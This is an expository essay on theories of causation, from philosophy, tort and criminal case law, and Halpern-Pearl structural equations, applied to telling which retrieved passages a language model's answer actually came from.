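An answer can also stay the same after a passage is altered, even though the passage was its source. In a case that Lewis takes from Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist wants Jones to act in a certain way. She reads his brain, sees that he is going to do it, and leaves him alone. If she had seen anything else, she would have taken control and made him do it. Jones's initial brain state causes his action, but no change to that state would have changed what he did.

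Some answering systems have a second program that checks the model's draft against a database and corrects it. Suppose the model takes 1931 from A and the checker leaves it unchanged. If A were changed to 1932, the checker would restore 1931. Deleting or altering A therefore doesn't change the final answer. Lewis again handles such cases with a chain, in which A influences the draft and the draft influences the final answer once the check is complete. Testers can trace this chain by examining the draft before the checker corrects it.

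However, following chains of dependence can identify causes that seem wrong. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, so a chain leads from the boulder to the survival, but it sounds wrong to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. Lewis accepts such conclusions and argues that people resist them because they confuse what generally helps with what caused the outcome this time. Similarly, a passage with a wrong date might prompt the model to consult the city register. If the register then supplies 1931, few readers would accept a citation to the passage with the wrong date.

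Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies both lessons to experiments in which researchers alter parts of a neural network and observe the output. These experiments miss causes when several are each sufficient to produce the output. Even if each step in a model depends on the one before it, the last step may not depend on the first, so a step-by-step trace needs separate evidence that the first step affects the last.

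### Dependence and production

In 2004 Hall argued that the word "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. Dependence, which comes from Hume, means that the second event would not have happened without the first. Production means that the first event helps to bring about the second. The two relations usually occur together, but either can occur alone.

Suzy's throw produced the shattering, although the shattering did not depend on it. An event can also depend on something that did not produce it, as when someone prevents a prevention. In an example of Hall's that Lewis repeats, a fighter pilot shoots down an interceptor that would have shot down a bomber. The bombing depends on the pilot, who had no part in dropping the bombs and may have been nowhere near the target. Outside circumstances also affect whether the bombing depends on the pilot. If the interceptor had been about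 to receive an order to turn back, the bombing would have gone ahead without the pilot.

Suppose that the bridge prompt contains only A and two new passages, G and F. G describes the bridge's plaque, which gives the date as 1929, and the model gives plaques priority over other sources. F is a notice that the plaque's date is wrong, and it doesn't include the right one. The model therefore disregards G and takes 1931 from A. If a tester deletes F, the answer changes to 1929, so the original answer depends on F even though F did not supply the date.

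This distinction fits the bridge example better than any single definition does. A deletion test measures dependence, but a reader who asks where the date came from is asking about production. The correct answers to these two questions can differ. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, goes further and argues that philosophers should describe the many ways events are bound together and stop searching for "the" causal relation.

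Production is harder to observe, though. The obvious method is to look for a process that runs uninterrupted from cause to effect. This distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's, but not the major's order from the sergeant's if both orders reach the soldiers and nothing blocks either. Similarly, a passage that is fully processed and then overridden could leave an uninterrupted trace inside the network.

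### Is each duplicate a cause, or only the pair?

When two rocks break a window together, deleting one throw does not save the window, but deleting both does. Some philosophers conclude that only the pair is a cause, and neither throw is one by itself. According to Schaffer, the theories of Mackie, Lewis (1986) and Daniel Hausman imply this view, although all three found the case intuitively unclear. On this view, if a model draws on both documents A and B, a citation to A alone names something that was not a cause.

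Schaffer argues that each throw is a cause, partly because each does what we expect causes to do. Anyone who knows about one throw can predict and explain the broken window. Throwing that rock harder would have broken the window more violently. A judge would not accept "I didn't do it" as a defense from either vandal. Prediction is the weakest of these points, since anyone who knows about Billy's late throw can also correctly predict that the bottle will break. The effect of throwing harder is better evidence, because it distinguishes the two rocks in the window case from a rock that arrives too late.

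Another argument for counting each rock as a cause is that if neither did anything to the window, it would be hard to explain how the two together broke it. If each contributes some of the force, it is hard to deny that each is a cause, especially since either contribution would have been enough. Schaffer adds that each rock has a complete path from hand to window, and that most theories of preemption now identify the real cause by its complete path. He concedes that this argument is only as good as those theories.

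The philosopher D. H. Mellor defended the view that the pair of rocks, rather than either rock alone, causes the window to break. He held that causes must make their effects more probable, and one rock cannot do so if the other has already made the breakage certain. Schaffer answers that ordinary cases of preemption refute this requirement. For example, a vandal with a weak arm may throw first and so stop a stronger vandal from throwing. This lowers the chance that the window will break, but if it does break, the weak vandal's throw is still the cause.

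Martin Bunzl denied that overdetermination occurs. He argued that each rock affects exactly how the window breaks, so each is necessary for that exact breakage and the two are joint causes. Schaffer replies that by this standard even a dog barking in the distance would help to cause a murder, because the sound slightly affects how it happens. *What Causally Insensitive Events Tell us About Overdetermination* (2014) also rejects the claim that all such cases involve joint causes. Bunzl's position is particularly hard to defend for a printed answer, because "1931" consists of the same four digits whether one passage supplied it or two. The probability behind the answer may differ, but relying on that difference brings back Schaffer's objection about tiny effects.

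Schaffer's view is more convincing where each passage contributes, and a citation to either A or B would then be faithful. The pair is still the right unit for working out what it would take to change the answer. It is also the right unit when a system answers only if two sources agree, because A and B are then joint causes even though they state the same fact. With three copies and the same rule, any two are enough. Schaffer mentions a similar case in which ten columns hold up a roof that needs only five.

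### The same results from different causes

The table shows three tests for each pattern. The prompts contain only the passages named, and the model has no memory of the date except in the last row. "Keep one alone" means removing every other passage. With two copies, this test is the same as deleting the other copy, so it adds no information.

Symmetric overdetermination and all three kinds of preemption give identical deletion test results. The model used both passages in symmetric overdetermination but only A in preemption, so a citation to B would be faithful only in the first case.

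| Pattern | Passages and how the model uses them | Remove one | Remove all those tested | Keep one alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint causes | C and D, both needed | Answer changes | Answer changes | Not enough |
| Symmetric overdetermination | A and B, both used | No change | Answer changes | Enough |
| Early preemption | A used; B ruled out before the model answers | No change | Answer changes | Enough |
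| Late preemption | A used; B still available until the model answers | No change | Answer changes | Enough |
| Trumping | A and B both read; A outranks B | No change | Answer changes | Enough |
| Agreement required | Three copies, any two needed | No change | Answer changes | Not enough |
| Prevented prevention | A gives the date; F discredits G; A and F tested | Answer changes | Answer changes | A is enough, F is not |
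| Passage and memory | A, with the date also in memory | No change | No change | Enough, but so is memory with no passage |

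## What courts ask when either of two causes would have been enough

Courts have to rule on real disputes that follow these patterns, even when intuitions are divided. If two fires merge and burn down a farm, a judge has to decide whether the railroad that started one of them must pay. Judges usually start with a test that works like deleting a single passage, and they have gradually worked out when to depart from it.

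### Changing one thing at a time

Under the but-for test, an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) that judges apply the test when they "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The employers in the case had fired workers for being gay or transgender. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids firing people "because of" their sex, and the court read those words as a but-for test. The employers had objected to traits they would have accepted in someone of a different sex, so changing only the worker's sex would have changed the outcome.

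The test can identify several causes of one event. In the court's example, one driver runs a red light, another turns without signaling, and they collide. If both mistakes were necessary for the collision, each is a but-for cause.

Six years earlier, in *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the same court had refused to relax the test for a drug that merely contributed to a death. Joshua Banka died after a binge on heroin, oxycodone and other drugs. Marcus Burrage had sold him the heroin, and federal law sets a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" the use of the drug supplied. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed. One thought Banka would have been much less likely to die without it, but neither could say that he would have lived. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and it convicted Burrage. All nine justices voted to reverse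 the conviction on that charge, although Burrage was still guilty of distributing heroin.

Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the court's opinion, relied on ordinary English. If a baseball team wins 1–0, the victory resulted from its first batter's home run. If the team wins 5–2, nobody would say that, because it would have won 4–2 without the home run. But the same is true of each of the five runs, so by this test no single run caused the victory.

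The government proposed a looser rule, under which a drug would count as a cause if it contributed to a mixture that was itself a but-for cause of death. It pointed out that at least 46% of overdose deaths in 2010 involved more than one drug. Scalia objected that nobody could say how large the contribution had to be. He asked whether it would be enough for the drug to make death 50% more likely, or 15%, or 5%, and answered, "Who knows." Testers who set a threshold for the leave-one-out score must also decide how large a contribution is enough.

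Suppose one attacker stabs a man while another shoots him, and each wound alone would have killed him. Courts generally hold each attacker liable for the killing, even though the victim would have died anyway. The justices did not have to decide whether to accept that exception, because no expert would say that the heroin alone would have killed Banka.

The Court therefore decided *Burrage* on doubt about whether Banka would have died without the heroin, not on proof that the other drugs would have killed him anyway. Unlike a court, which cannot rerun Banka's last night without the heroin, a tester can rerun a model without a passage.

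### Two fires that merged

Jacob Anderson, a Minnesota landowner, said that a spark from a locomotive had started a fire in a nearby bog in August 1918, and that it smoldered there until October 12, when great fires swept through the northeast of the state. The trial judge told the jury to ask whether the bog fire was "a material or substantial factor" in the damage to his property, and the jury found for Anderson. The railway argued that it owed him nothing if its fire had combined with others that no one was legally responsible for and that would have destroyed his property anyway. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S.P. & S.S.M.R. Co* (1920), the Supreme Court of Minnesota rejected this argument and upheld the verdict.

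The judges compared the case with one in which two railroads each start a fire and the fires unite. Both railroads are then liable, even if either fire alone would have been enough to cause the damage. The judges refused to let a railroad escape liability merely because nobody knew how the other fire had started.

The decision is less clear-cut than its reputation suggests. A state law already made railroads liable for fires from their engines without proof of negligence, although the judges thought the result would have been the same without it. They also doubted whether the evidence showed that other fires would have destroyed the property independently, and only assumed so for the sake of argument. Anderson himself said the bog fire had burned his property shortly before a great fire reached it, which would make this a case of preemption, like Suzy's rock arriving before Billy's.

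The facts were better established in *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court (1927). A locomotive had started a fire northeast of the plaintiff's property, and a fire of unknown origin approached from the northwest. The fires joined 940 feet north of the property and destroyed it, though either alone would have done so. The court held the railroad liable for the whole loss. It reasoned that if each of two wrongdoers could use the other's fire as a defense, both would escape liability and the innocent owner would bear the loss.

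The court would not have applied this rule if the railroad's fire had united with one started by lightning, and it thought that a much larger forest fire might also relieve the railroad from liability by absorbing the smaller one. But the two fires in this case were roughly equal in size, and the judges were sure that a person had started the second. They also held that a railroad claiming either exception must prove it.

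### From "substantial factor" to section 27

Courts often explained decisions like *Anderson* by calling the defendant's act a "substantial factor" in the harm. A judge can use this phrase to hold both fire-setters liable, but it doesn't explain how to tell a substantial factor from an insubstantial one. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, quotes the legal scholar Dan Dobbs, who called the phrase "not so much a test as an incantation". Weigand complains that courts now use it in all kinds of cases with several defendants, although it was never meant to replace the but-for test in them.

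Some courts have returned to the but-for test. Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court in Massachusetts decided it is the right standard in most cases, including most with several alleged causes. The court followed the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, which dropped the substantial-factor test in 2010.

The Restatement keeps the but-for test as the general rule, with a narrow exception in section 27. It applies when there are several acts and any one of them, without the others, would have caused the injury or damage "at the same time". In that case, "each act is regarded as a factual cause of the harm". *Judicial Opinions* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2022) traces this rule to *Anderson*. Sebok (2024) explains that the rule applies whether the second cause is innocent or wrongful, so the railroad's fire would still be a cause if lightning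 had started the other fire.

The words "at the same time" keep the rule from treating a late backup as a cause. A fire that would have reached the farm an hour later, for example, doesn't qualify. Timing helps less with a language model, because nothing in a printed answer corresponds to the hour's delay.

In the bridge example, section 27 corrects the verdict on A and B, since either alone would have produced the answer. C and D are less clear-cut, because neither is enough without the other. Multi-part duplicates like this need a test that applies to groups of evidence.

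### More people than it took to push the bus

The UK's highest court faced an extreme version of the problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many businesses were insured against losses from an infectious disease occurring within a set distance of their premises, typically 25 miles. The government closed businesses in response to cases across the country. Insurers argued that they owed nothing, because the same closures would have happened without the few cases within that distance of any one business.

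The UK Supreme Court ruled against the insurers in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021). It compared the cases of disease behind a government measure to twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No individual's push was necessary or sufficient. If every cause had to pass the but-for test, nobody would have caused the bus to be destroyed, which the judges considered absurd. They held that all the individual cases of disease up to the date of a government measure were equally effective causes of it. A business needed to show only that at least one case had occurred by then within the area its policy covered.

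The insurers also proposed comparing all the cases inside the circle, as a group, with the far larger group outside. The judges rejected this weighing of causes as unworkable and unreasonable. According to ICLR, a publisher of English law reports, a later court confirmed that the test does not change back to but-for as the circle gets smaller.

A grounded model can produce an answer in the same way. Suppose a prompt contains twenty reviews of a film, fourteen of them favorable, and the model answers that most reviewers liked it. Deleting one favorable review leaves thirteen out of nineteen, so the answer stays the same. Keeping one review and deleting the rest doesn't show what most reviewers thought. A tester who used only these two tests would find no source for the answer, even though it came entirely from the reviews.

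The UK Supreme Court's ruling was partly about what the parties to an insurance contract had agreed. The court thought it unreasonable to suppose that they meant uninsured cases outside the circle to cancel the cover for cases inside it. The ruling does not imply that every small contribution to an event is a legal cause. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned differently about the 5–2 baseball game. The winning team scored more runs than it needed, just as more people pushed the bus than were needed, yet Scalia thought it odd to say that the victory resulted from the first run. He was interpreting a criminal statute, where doubts about meaning favor the defendant.

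### A necessary element of a sufficient set

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test for all these cases in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). Under it, a condition is a cause of a result if and only if it was a necessary element of a set of actual earlier conditions that was sufficient for the result. Lawyers call this the NESS test, from "necessary element of a sufficient set". It resembles Mackie's INUS condition, but the NESS test allows a cause to be sufficient alone and allows other sufficient sets to be present on the same occasion.

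Wright built on *Causation in the Law* (1959) by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They treated a factor as causally relevant if it was needed to complete a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. They then used common-sense principles to decide which of these factors should be called causes. For example, they argued that someone else's deliberate act can break the link between an earlier act and the harm. Wright wanted to separate the factual part of their account from such judgments.

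Under the but-for test, a cause must be necessary for the result. Under NESS, it only has to be a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. In the case of the merged fires, the railroad's fire, the dry timber and the wind were enough to destroy the farm without the second fire. The timber and wind alone were not enough, so the railroad's fire is a cause. The same reasoning, with the second fire in place of the railroad's, makes the second fire a cause too.

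The bus case works the same way. If fourteen people were needed, the pushes of any fourteen of the twenty are sufficient together, but not if one of those pushes is removed. Every person belongs to at least one such group, so every push is a cause.

The table shows how the tests apply to the five bridge passages. Every set includes, as background conditions, the question and the model's ability to read and combine passages.

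| Passage | Answer changes without it (but-for) | Enough without the other passages | Needed by some sufficient set (NESS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes, {A} |
| B | No | Yes | Yes, {B} |
| C | No | No | Yes, {C, D} |
| D | No | No | Yes, {C, D} |
| E | No | No | No |

E fails the test because any set that yields 1931 with E also yields it without E. Without the necessity requirement, this irrelevant passage would count as a cause, because it belongs to the sufficient set {A, E}.

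Wright also extended the test to unequal contributions. Suppose five units of pollution are enough to cause an injury, and one factory discharges five units while another discharges two. The second factory's waste is neither necessary nor sufficient for the injury, but Wright counts it as a cause because its two units and three of the first factory's units form a sufficient set that needs both parts. Weigand objects to this kind of result and warns that the Restatement's related idea of causal sets could make people liable for conduct that was neither a but-for cause nor sufficient for the harm.

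The extension works because units of waste are interchangeable. A sentence that dates the bridge to 1931 can't be divided into five equal parts, so there is no obvious way to take three-fifths of it and let a vaguer passage supply the rest. A passage that dates the opening only to "the early 1930s" passes the test when another passage narrows the year enough that the two together give 1931. It fails when the only other passage is A, which gives the year by itself.

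### The water that was poisoned and then drained

Preemption is a harder case for NESS. In a well-known legal puzzle, a traveler sets out across a desert with one keg of water. An enemy secretly poisons it. A second enemy, who doesn't know about the poison, drains the keg, and the traveler dies of thirst. Under the but-for test, neither enemy caused the death, because the traveler would have died of thirst without the poison and of poison without the draining.

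Wright's NESS test seems to give the right result. The empty keg, the heat and the lack of any other water were together sufficient for death by thirst, and they would not have been sufficient without the draining. A set that explains death by poison would have to include the traveler drinking the poison. The test counts only conditions that actually occurred, and the traveler never drank the poison, so the poisoner did not cause the death.

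Richard Fumerton and Ken Kress challenged this reasoning in *Causation and the Law* (2001) by asking what "sufficient" means. One natural answer is that a set of conditions is sufficient if, given the laws of nature, the result is bound to follow whenever those conditions hold. Suppose a set contains these facts: the traveler is deep in the desert, the keg is the only possible source of water, and its contents have been poisoned. The traveler is bound to die, because drinking the water is fatal and so is going without it, whether the traveler refuses it or somebody drains the keg. If the poisoning is removed from the set, the traveler might drink good water and live. The poisoning is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set of actual conditions, even though nobody drank the poison.

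Wright can exclude the poisoner only by requiring that the set be *causally* sufficient, meaning that its conditions actually bring about the death. But then the definition of a cause relies on the idea of causing, which it was supposed to explain.

Wright accepted that he meant causal sufficiency, but replied in *The NESS Account of Natural Causation* (2011) that this does not make the test circular, because causal laws define causal sufficiency. A causal law lists the conditions under which one kind of event produces another, and a set of conditions is causally sufficient only when it meets all of them. The law by which this poison kills requires that the victim swallow it. The traveler swallowed nothing from the keg, so the poisoning was never completed, regardless of what else guaranteed the death.

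This defends the test well as a way for courts to organize what they know about poison and thirst, but less well as a definition of causation for someone who doesn't yet know which processes took place. A pathologist can check the traveler's stomach for poison, but a tester who sees only a model's answers has no equivalent examination.

The bridge example has the same gap. Suppose the model took the date from A and ignored B. Since no passage gives a different year, B and the lack of any contradiction are together enough to guarantee the answer 1931, and they would not be enough without B. On the broad reading of "sufficient", B is therefore a cause. On Wright's reading, B is a cause only if the model carried out the steps that lead from B to the answer, and the tester is trying to find out whether it did. Formal versions of NESS are meant to represent these steps explicitly, but someone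 still has to establish that the model follows them.

### Liability and the burden of proof

Testers need the but-for test to find out whether withdrawing one document would change an answer. They can use NESS, on its broad reading, to find every passage that could have supplied the answer, perhaps in order to remove them all. Neither test shows which passage the model used.

American employment law comes closer to that question. In 1991 Congress allowed workers to win some discrimination cases by showing that a trait such as sex was a "motivating factor" in an employer's decision, even if the employer would have made the same decision without it. The worker then has to show what went into the decision. A changed outcome can be evidence of that, as can the employer's remarks at the time. A model's citations are weaker evidence because they may be post-rationalised.

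Other legal rules have no counterpart in the workings of a model, because courts also have to decide who should pay. For example, the lightning exception in *Kingston* cannot rest on a physical difference between the fires, since flames burn a farm the same way whatever started them. Sebok, in *Damages*, notes that section 27 leaves the division of liability between sufficient causes to a separate rule. Similarly, an editor may prefer to cite the city register rather than a newspaper that copied it, but that preference is not evidence that the model relied on the register.

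Courts also need a rule for cases in which the evidence does not show who caused the harm. In *Cook v. Lewis*, two hunters fired at practically the same time and a third man was hit in the face. The jury found that one of the two had shot him but could not say which, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order for a new trial. Only one shooter was responsible for the injury, so the case involved an unidentified cause rather than two sufficient causes. Under section 28 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, the burden of proof can move to the defendants in such a case. The plaintiff must sue all of them and prove that each wrongfully exposed him to the risk and that at least one caused the harm. Each defendant then has to prove that he was not the cause.

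That rule protects an injured person who cannot reasonably be expected to identify the culprit, but it does not show who fired the shot. The operator of an answering system may reasonably adopt a similar rule, such as treating every citation as unproven until a test supports it, especially where a wrong citation could do serious harm. If A and B could each have supplied the date and the evidence doesn't show which one did, the operator can choose how to treat the citation, but the tester should still report the source as unknown.

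## Defining a cause by what happens when the alternatives are removed

Wright could clear the poisoner in the desert case because he knew the steps by which poison kills. Computer scientists write such steps as equations and use them to fix the but-for test. Before removing a possible cause, they remove or hold fixed whatever else might have produced the result. If the result then depends on that possible cause, they may count it as a cause, even though removing it alone would not have changed the result.

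### Writing the steps as equations

A structural equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the example of a forest that burns after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes, M be 1 if the arsonist drops a match, and F be 1 if the forest burns, with each variable 0 otherwise. If either event is enough to start the fire, the equation is F = L or M. If the fire needs both, the equation is F = L and M.

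The equations run in one direction, so changing L may change F, but preventing the fire would not prevent the lightning. To find what would have happened without lightning, the modeler sets L to 0, leaves the other equations alone and recalculates F. Researchers call this an intervention, and deleting a passage from a prompt is another example. Conditions the modeler takes for granted, such as dry wood, cannot count as causes.

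For the bridge prompt, let each letter be 1 if that passage is present and 0 if it is absent, and let Y be 1 if the model answers 1931. Then

Y = A or B or (C and D)

Passage E does not appear in the equation because it never affects the answer.

### Three conditions for a cause

In 2005 Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed three conditions that a fact, or a set of facts, must meet to be an actual cause of an outcome:

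1. The fact and the outcome both occurred.
2. The outcome depends on the fact under some contingency, meaning a particular setting of other variables. With the contingency in place, changing the fact must make the outcome disappear. If the fact stays as it was, the outcome must survive the contingency. It must also survive if only part of the contingency is in place, or if any of the remaining variables go back to their actual values.
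3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions. Otherwise, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire.

Condition 2 includes the survival requirement because a contingency can make a fact that played no part look like a cause. In one of Halpern's examples, a man loads a gun for a second man, who never fires it, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead. If the second man had fired and the third had not, the death would have depended on the loading, so the 2001 version of the definition wrongly called the loading a cause. The 2005 version also tests each part of the contingency separately. If the third man doesn't shoot and nothing else changes, the prisoner lives even though the gun is loaded, so the loading fails the test.

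A contingency can set other variables to values they never had or hold them at their actual values. Holding a variable fixed matters when removing the candidate cause would otherwise change it, as when the removal would activate a backup.

Halpern's modified definition of 2015 allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. A set of facts is a cause if changing all of them, with some other variables frozen in this way, makes the outcome disappear, and if no smaller set has this effect. The definition no longer needs the survival requirement, because freezing variables at their actual values cannot by itself change the actual outcome. If a cause has several members, Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause".

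### The bridge under both definitions

Passage A is a cause under the 2005 definition, with the removal of B and C as the contingency. Once they are removed, the mayor's term no longer yields a date, so the model answers 1931 if A is present and says it does not know if A is absent. With A present, the model also still answers 1931 if B, C, or both are removed. B is a cause by the same reasoning. For C and D, the contingency is the removal of A and B. The answer then needs both C and D, so both are causes. No contingency makes the answer depend on E.

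The modified definition does not allow the tester to remove B and C as a contingency, because both were in the prompt. As long as B stays in, removing A does not change the answer. To change it, the tester must remove at least one passage from every evidence path, so the causes are the sets {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}, and A is part of both. Each is a minimal flipping set, meaning that removing the whole set changes the answer but removing only part of it does not.

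Both definitions count A, B, C and D as causes and reject E, as the broad reading of NESS did. They agree whenever the model contains only passages and an answer, and removing a passage can never produce the answer.

The two definitions classify the passages differently, though. In the forest fire example, the lightning is a cause under the 2005 definition whether the fire needed both the lightning and the match or only one of them. Under the modified definition, the lightning is a cause by itself if the fire needed both, and only part of a cause if either was enough. The modified wording is more useful for a report on citations, because readers can tell from it whether removing the cited passage alone would change the answer.

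Databases offer a close parallel to prompts. *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) defines a contingency as a set of records to delete before testing a candidate cause. In its example, a user thinking of Tim Burton asks a film database for the genres of films directed by someone named Burton, and is surprised to find musicals. The database contains three directors named Burton who made musicals. Deleting Tim Burton's *Sweeney Todd* leaves "musical" in the result, but if the user first deletes the other two directors, deleting *Sweeney Todd* removes it.

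### Degree of responsibility

An election won 11–0 has the same outcome if any one voter switches sides, and so does an election won 1001–0, but a single vote seems to matter less in the larger one. In 2004 Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measured this difference with a degree of responsibility,

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the candidate. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch before one vote decides the result, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, every vote for the winner is already decisive and scores 1.

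In the bridge example, the answer depends on A once B and either C or D are removed. Once A and B are removed, it depends on both C and D. Each case takes two removals, so A, B, C and D each score 1/3. E scores 0, whereas all five leave-one-out scores were zero.

The measure also handles the earlier example of twenty film reviews, fourteen of them favorable. Deleting seven favorable reviews leaves seven out of thirteen, still a majority. Deleting one more leaves six out of twelve, so the model can no longer answer that most reviewers liked the film. Each favorable review therefore scores 1/8.

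These scores are not shares of the credit. The four bridge scores add up to 4/3, whereas Shapley values divide a fixed total among the passages. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for tracing harmful outcomes in systems of several AI agents, makes the same point about its own scores and gives 1/2 each to two commands that are each sufficient alone. The score measures how much backup a passage has, not how much of the answer came from it. Adding a third copy of the date to the bridge prompt lowers A's score from 1/3 to 1/4, even if the model handles A exactly as before.

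It also ignores how directly a passage states the fact. C scores as much as A, although C never mentions 1931.

Finding the smallest contingency can take a lot of computation, since twenty passages give more than a million possible prompts. Meliou and colleagues prove that computing responsibility is fast for some kinds of database query and NP-hard for others, for which no known method is fast in every case.

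### Two throws and two hits

If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's arrives, a model whose only variables are the two throws and the bottle cannot identify her throw as the cause. Its one equation treats the throws alike, since the bottle shatters if Suzy throws or Billy throws. Under the 2005 definition both throws are causes, and under the modified one they are parts of a single cause. Both verdicts would be right if the rocks had hit the bottle at the same time.

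Halpern and Pearl therefore add a variable for each hit:

- Suzy's rock hits if she throws.
- Billy's rock hits the intact bottle if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and only Suzy's rock hits it. Removing only her throw does not save the bottle, because Billy's rock then hits it. But the modified definition allows the tester to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. With that fact held fixed, removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle whole, so her throw is a cause by itself. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits whether or not he throws, and removing his throw does not save the bottle whichever actual facts are held fixed. The pair of throws is not a cause either, because Suzy's throw passes the test alone and a cause cannot include unnecessary parts.

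The 2005 definition can also show that Suzy's throw is a cause by supposing that Billy does not throw. To rule out Billy's throw, however, it needs the same fact about his rock, that it did not hit. If Suzy had not thrown, the shattering would depend on Billy's throw. But even with Billy throwing, there would be no shattering once "Billy's rock hits" was set back to its actual value, no. Both definitions therefore use what happened between the throws and the shattering to identify Suzy's throw as the only cause.

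Halpern and Pearl conclude from this that, in general, a model can show which candidate was the cause only if it includes a variable whose value depends on which one it was. They compare this variable to evidence in a murder trial, where the side on which the bullet entered can show who fired the fatal shot.

The frozen fact requires an odd situation, though, in which Suzy does not throw, Billy throws accurately, and his rock still misses an intact bottle. Chockler and Halpern concede that this may be unreasonable to consider. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if they allow it, because no variable has to change from its actual value, but 1/2 if they forbid it, because the test must then suppose that Billy did not throw. *AUDITA* counts frozen variables in its formula, so it would give 1/2 either way. Dyrkolbotn objects that the equations rule this situation out, and would rather treat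 Billy's failure to hit the bottle as direct evidence that he did not help to break it.

### Why deletion cannot tell duplicates from backups

Grounded models can have the same structure. Suppose a prompt contains only A and B, which both give the date as 1931, and neither of two models has memorized the date. One model uses both copies. The other uses A, and uses B only if A is missing.

| Passages in the prompt | Used by the model that reads both | Used by the model that stops at the first | Answer from either model |
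|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A and B | A | 1931 |
| A | A | A | 1931 |
| B | B | B | 1931 |
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Does not know |

The last column is the same for both models because their equations give the same answer in every case. One model reads both A and B, and answers 1931 if either is present. The other model answers 1931 if A is present, or if B is present and A is not.

Now suppose that a tester can only delete passages and read the answers. Both models give the same answer to every such prompt, so their results are identical however long the testing continues, even if the tester chooses each prompt based on earlier answers. Anything calculated from the results is also identical, including leave-one-out scores, degrees of responsibility and Shapley values. Any rule that uses these results to decide whether a model used B must therefore give the same verdict for both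 models, and that verdict is wrong for one of them.

This proves that deletion cannot separate overdetermination from preemption. The argument holds for any number of evidence paths, since one model can follow every path while another stops at the first that works, and both will answer whenever at least one path is intact. It also holds when answers vary between runs or when the tester measures probabilities, if the two models have the same probabilities for every prompt. Real models will seldom match so exactly, but a small difference in probability is informative about B only if the tester already knows how the two ways of reading would differ.

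The actual causes still differ between the two models. If we add variables for which copies the model used, the modified definition counts A and B together as the cause in the model that reads both. In the model that stops at the first copy, A alone is the cause, because the tester can hold fixed that the model did not use B, just as Halpern held fixed that Billy's rock did not hit.

Researchers can still calculate responsibility without seeing inside a system. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) describes using it to score the inputs to a classifier treated as a black box. For both models in the table, this method gives A and B a score of 1/2 each. Those scores are right for the model that reads both inputs, but B should score 0 for the model that stops after reading A.

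A tester could average over the possibilities. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what someone believes about the situation. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, that one has responsibility 1 and the others 0. But if each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A tester who thought the two models equally likely could give B an expected responsibility of ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = ¼. Deletion results should not change the tester's belief that the models are equally likely, because both models predict the same results.

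The proof covers only tests that delete passages and read answers, not tests that change the year in B or inspect the network while it runs. If the prompt has only one path and neither model has memorized the fact, both models use the same passage, so there is no difference between them for a test to detect.

### Verdicts that depend on the chosen variables

Adding variables to a model can change what counts as a cause even if the added variables leave the outcome the same in every case. Halpern shows this with the version of the forest fire example in which either the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire.

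| Variables added between the candidates and the fire | Verdict under the modified definition |
|---|---|
| None | Lightning and match together are the cause |
| Lightning only; match only; both | Lightning is a cause, and so is the match |
| Match without lightning | Lightning is the only cause of the two |

The forest burns in the same circumstances in all three models. In the last model, the match is not even part of a cause, although nothing in the story gives the lightning priority. The last model's equations have the same form as those of the language model that stops at passage A.

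Halpern and Pearl accept that every verdict is relative to a causal model, and they regard this as an advantage because it directs the argument to which model better represents the world. That works in a courtroom, where witnesses can describe the sequence of events. It is less helpful to a tester who has only a language model's answers, because the competing causal models differ in how they assume the language model reads. A tester who assumes that it reads A first will conclude that A was the source.

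In an example Dyrkolbotn uses to show that a verdict can also depend on which alternatives the modeler allows, Jane gives Bob half a dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given either half a dose or a whole one, Jane is part of the cause under the modified definition, because both women would have had to give less for Bob to live. If Julie could also have given him nothing, her dose alone is the cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on what Julie might have done instead.

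The same thing can happen with passages. Suppose a prompt contains A and a vague passage that puts the bridge's opening "in the early 1930s". If the tester deletes A, the model can no longer answer 1931, so A is the cause. But if the tester only ever replaces A with a sentence saying that the bridge opened in a year ending in 1, the model can still work out 1931 by combining that sentence with the vague passage. The answer then changes only if the vague passage is removed too. This makes the vague passage part of the cause, although the original prompt and answer have not changed.

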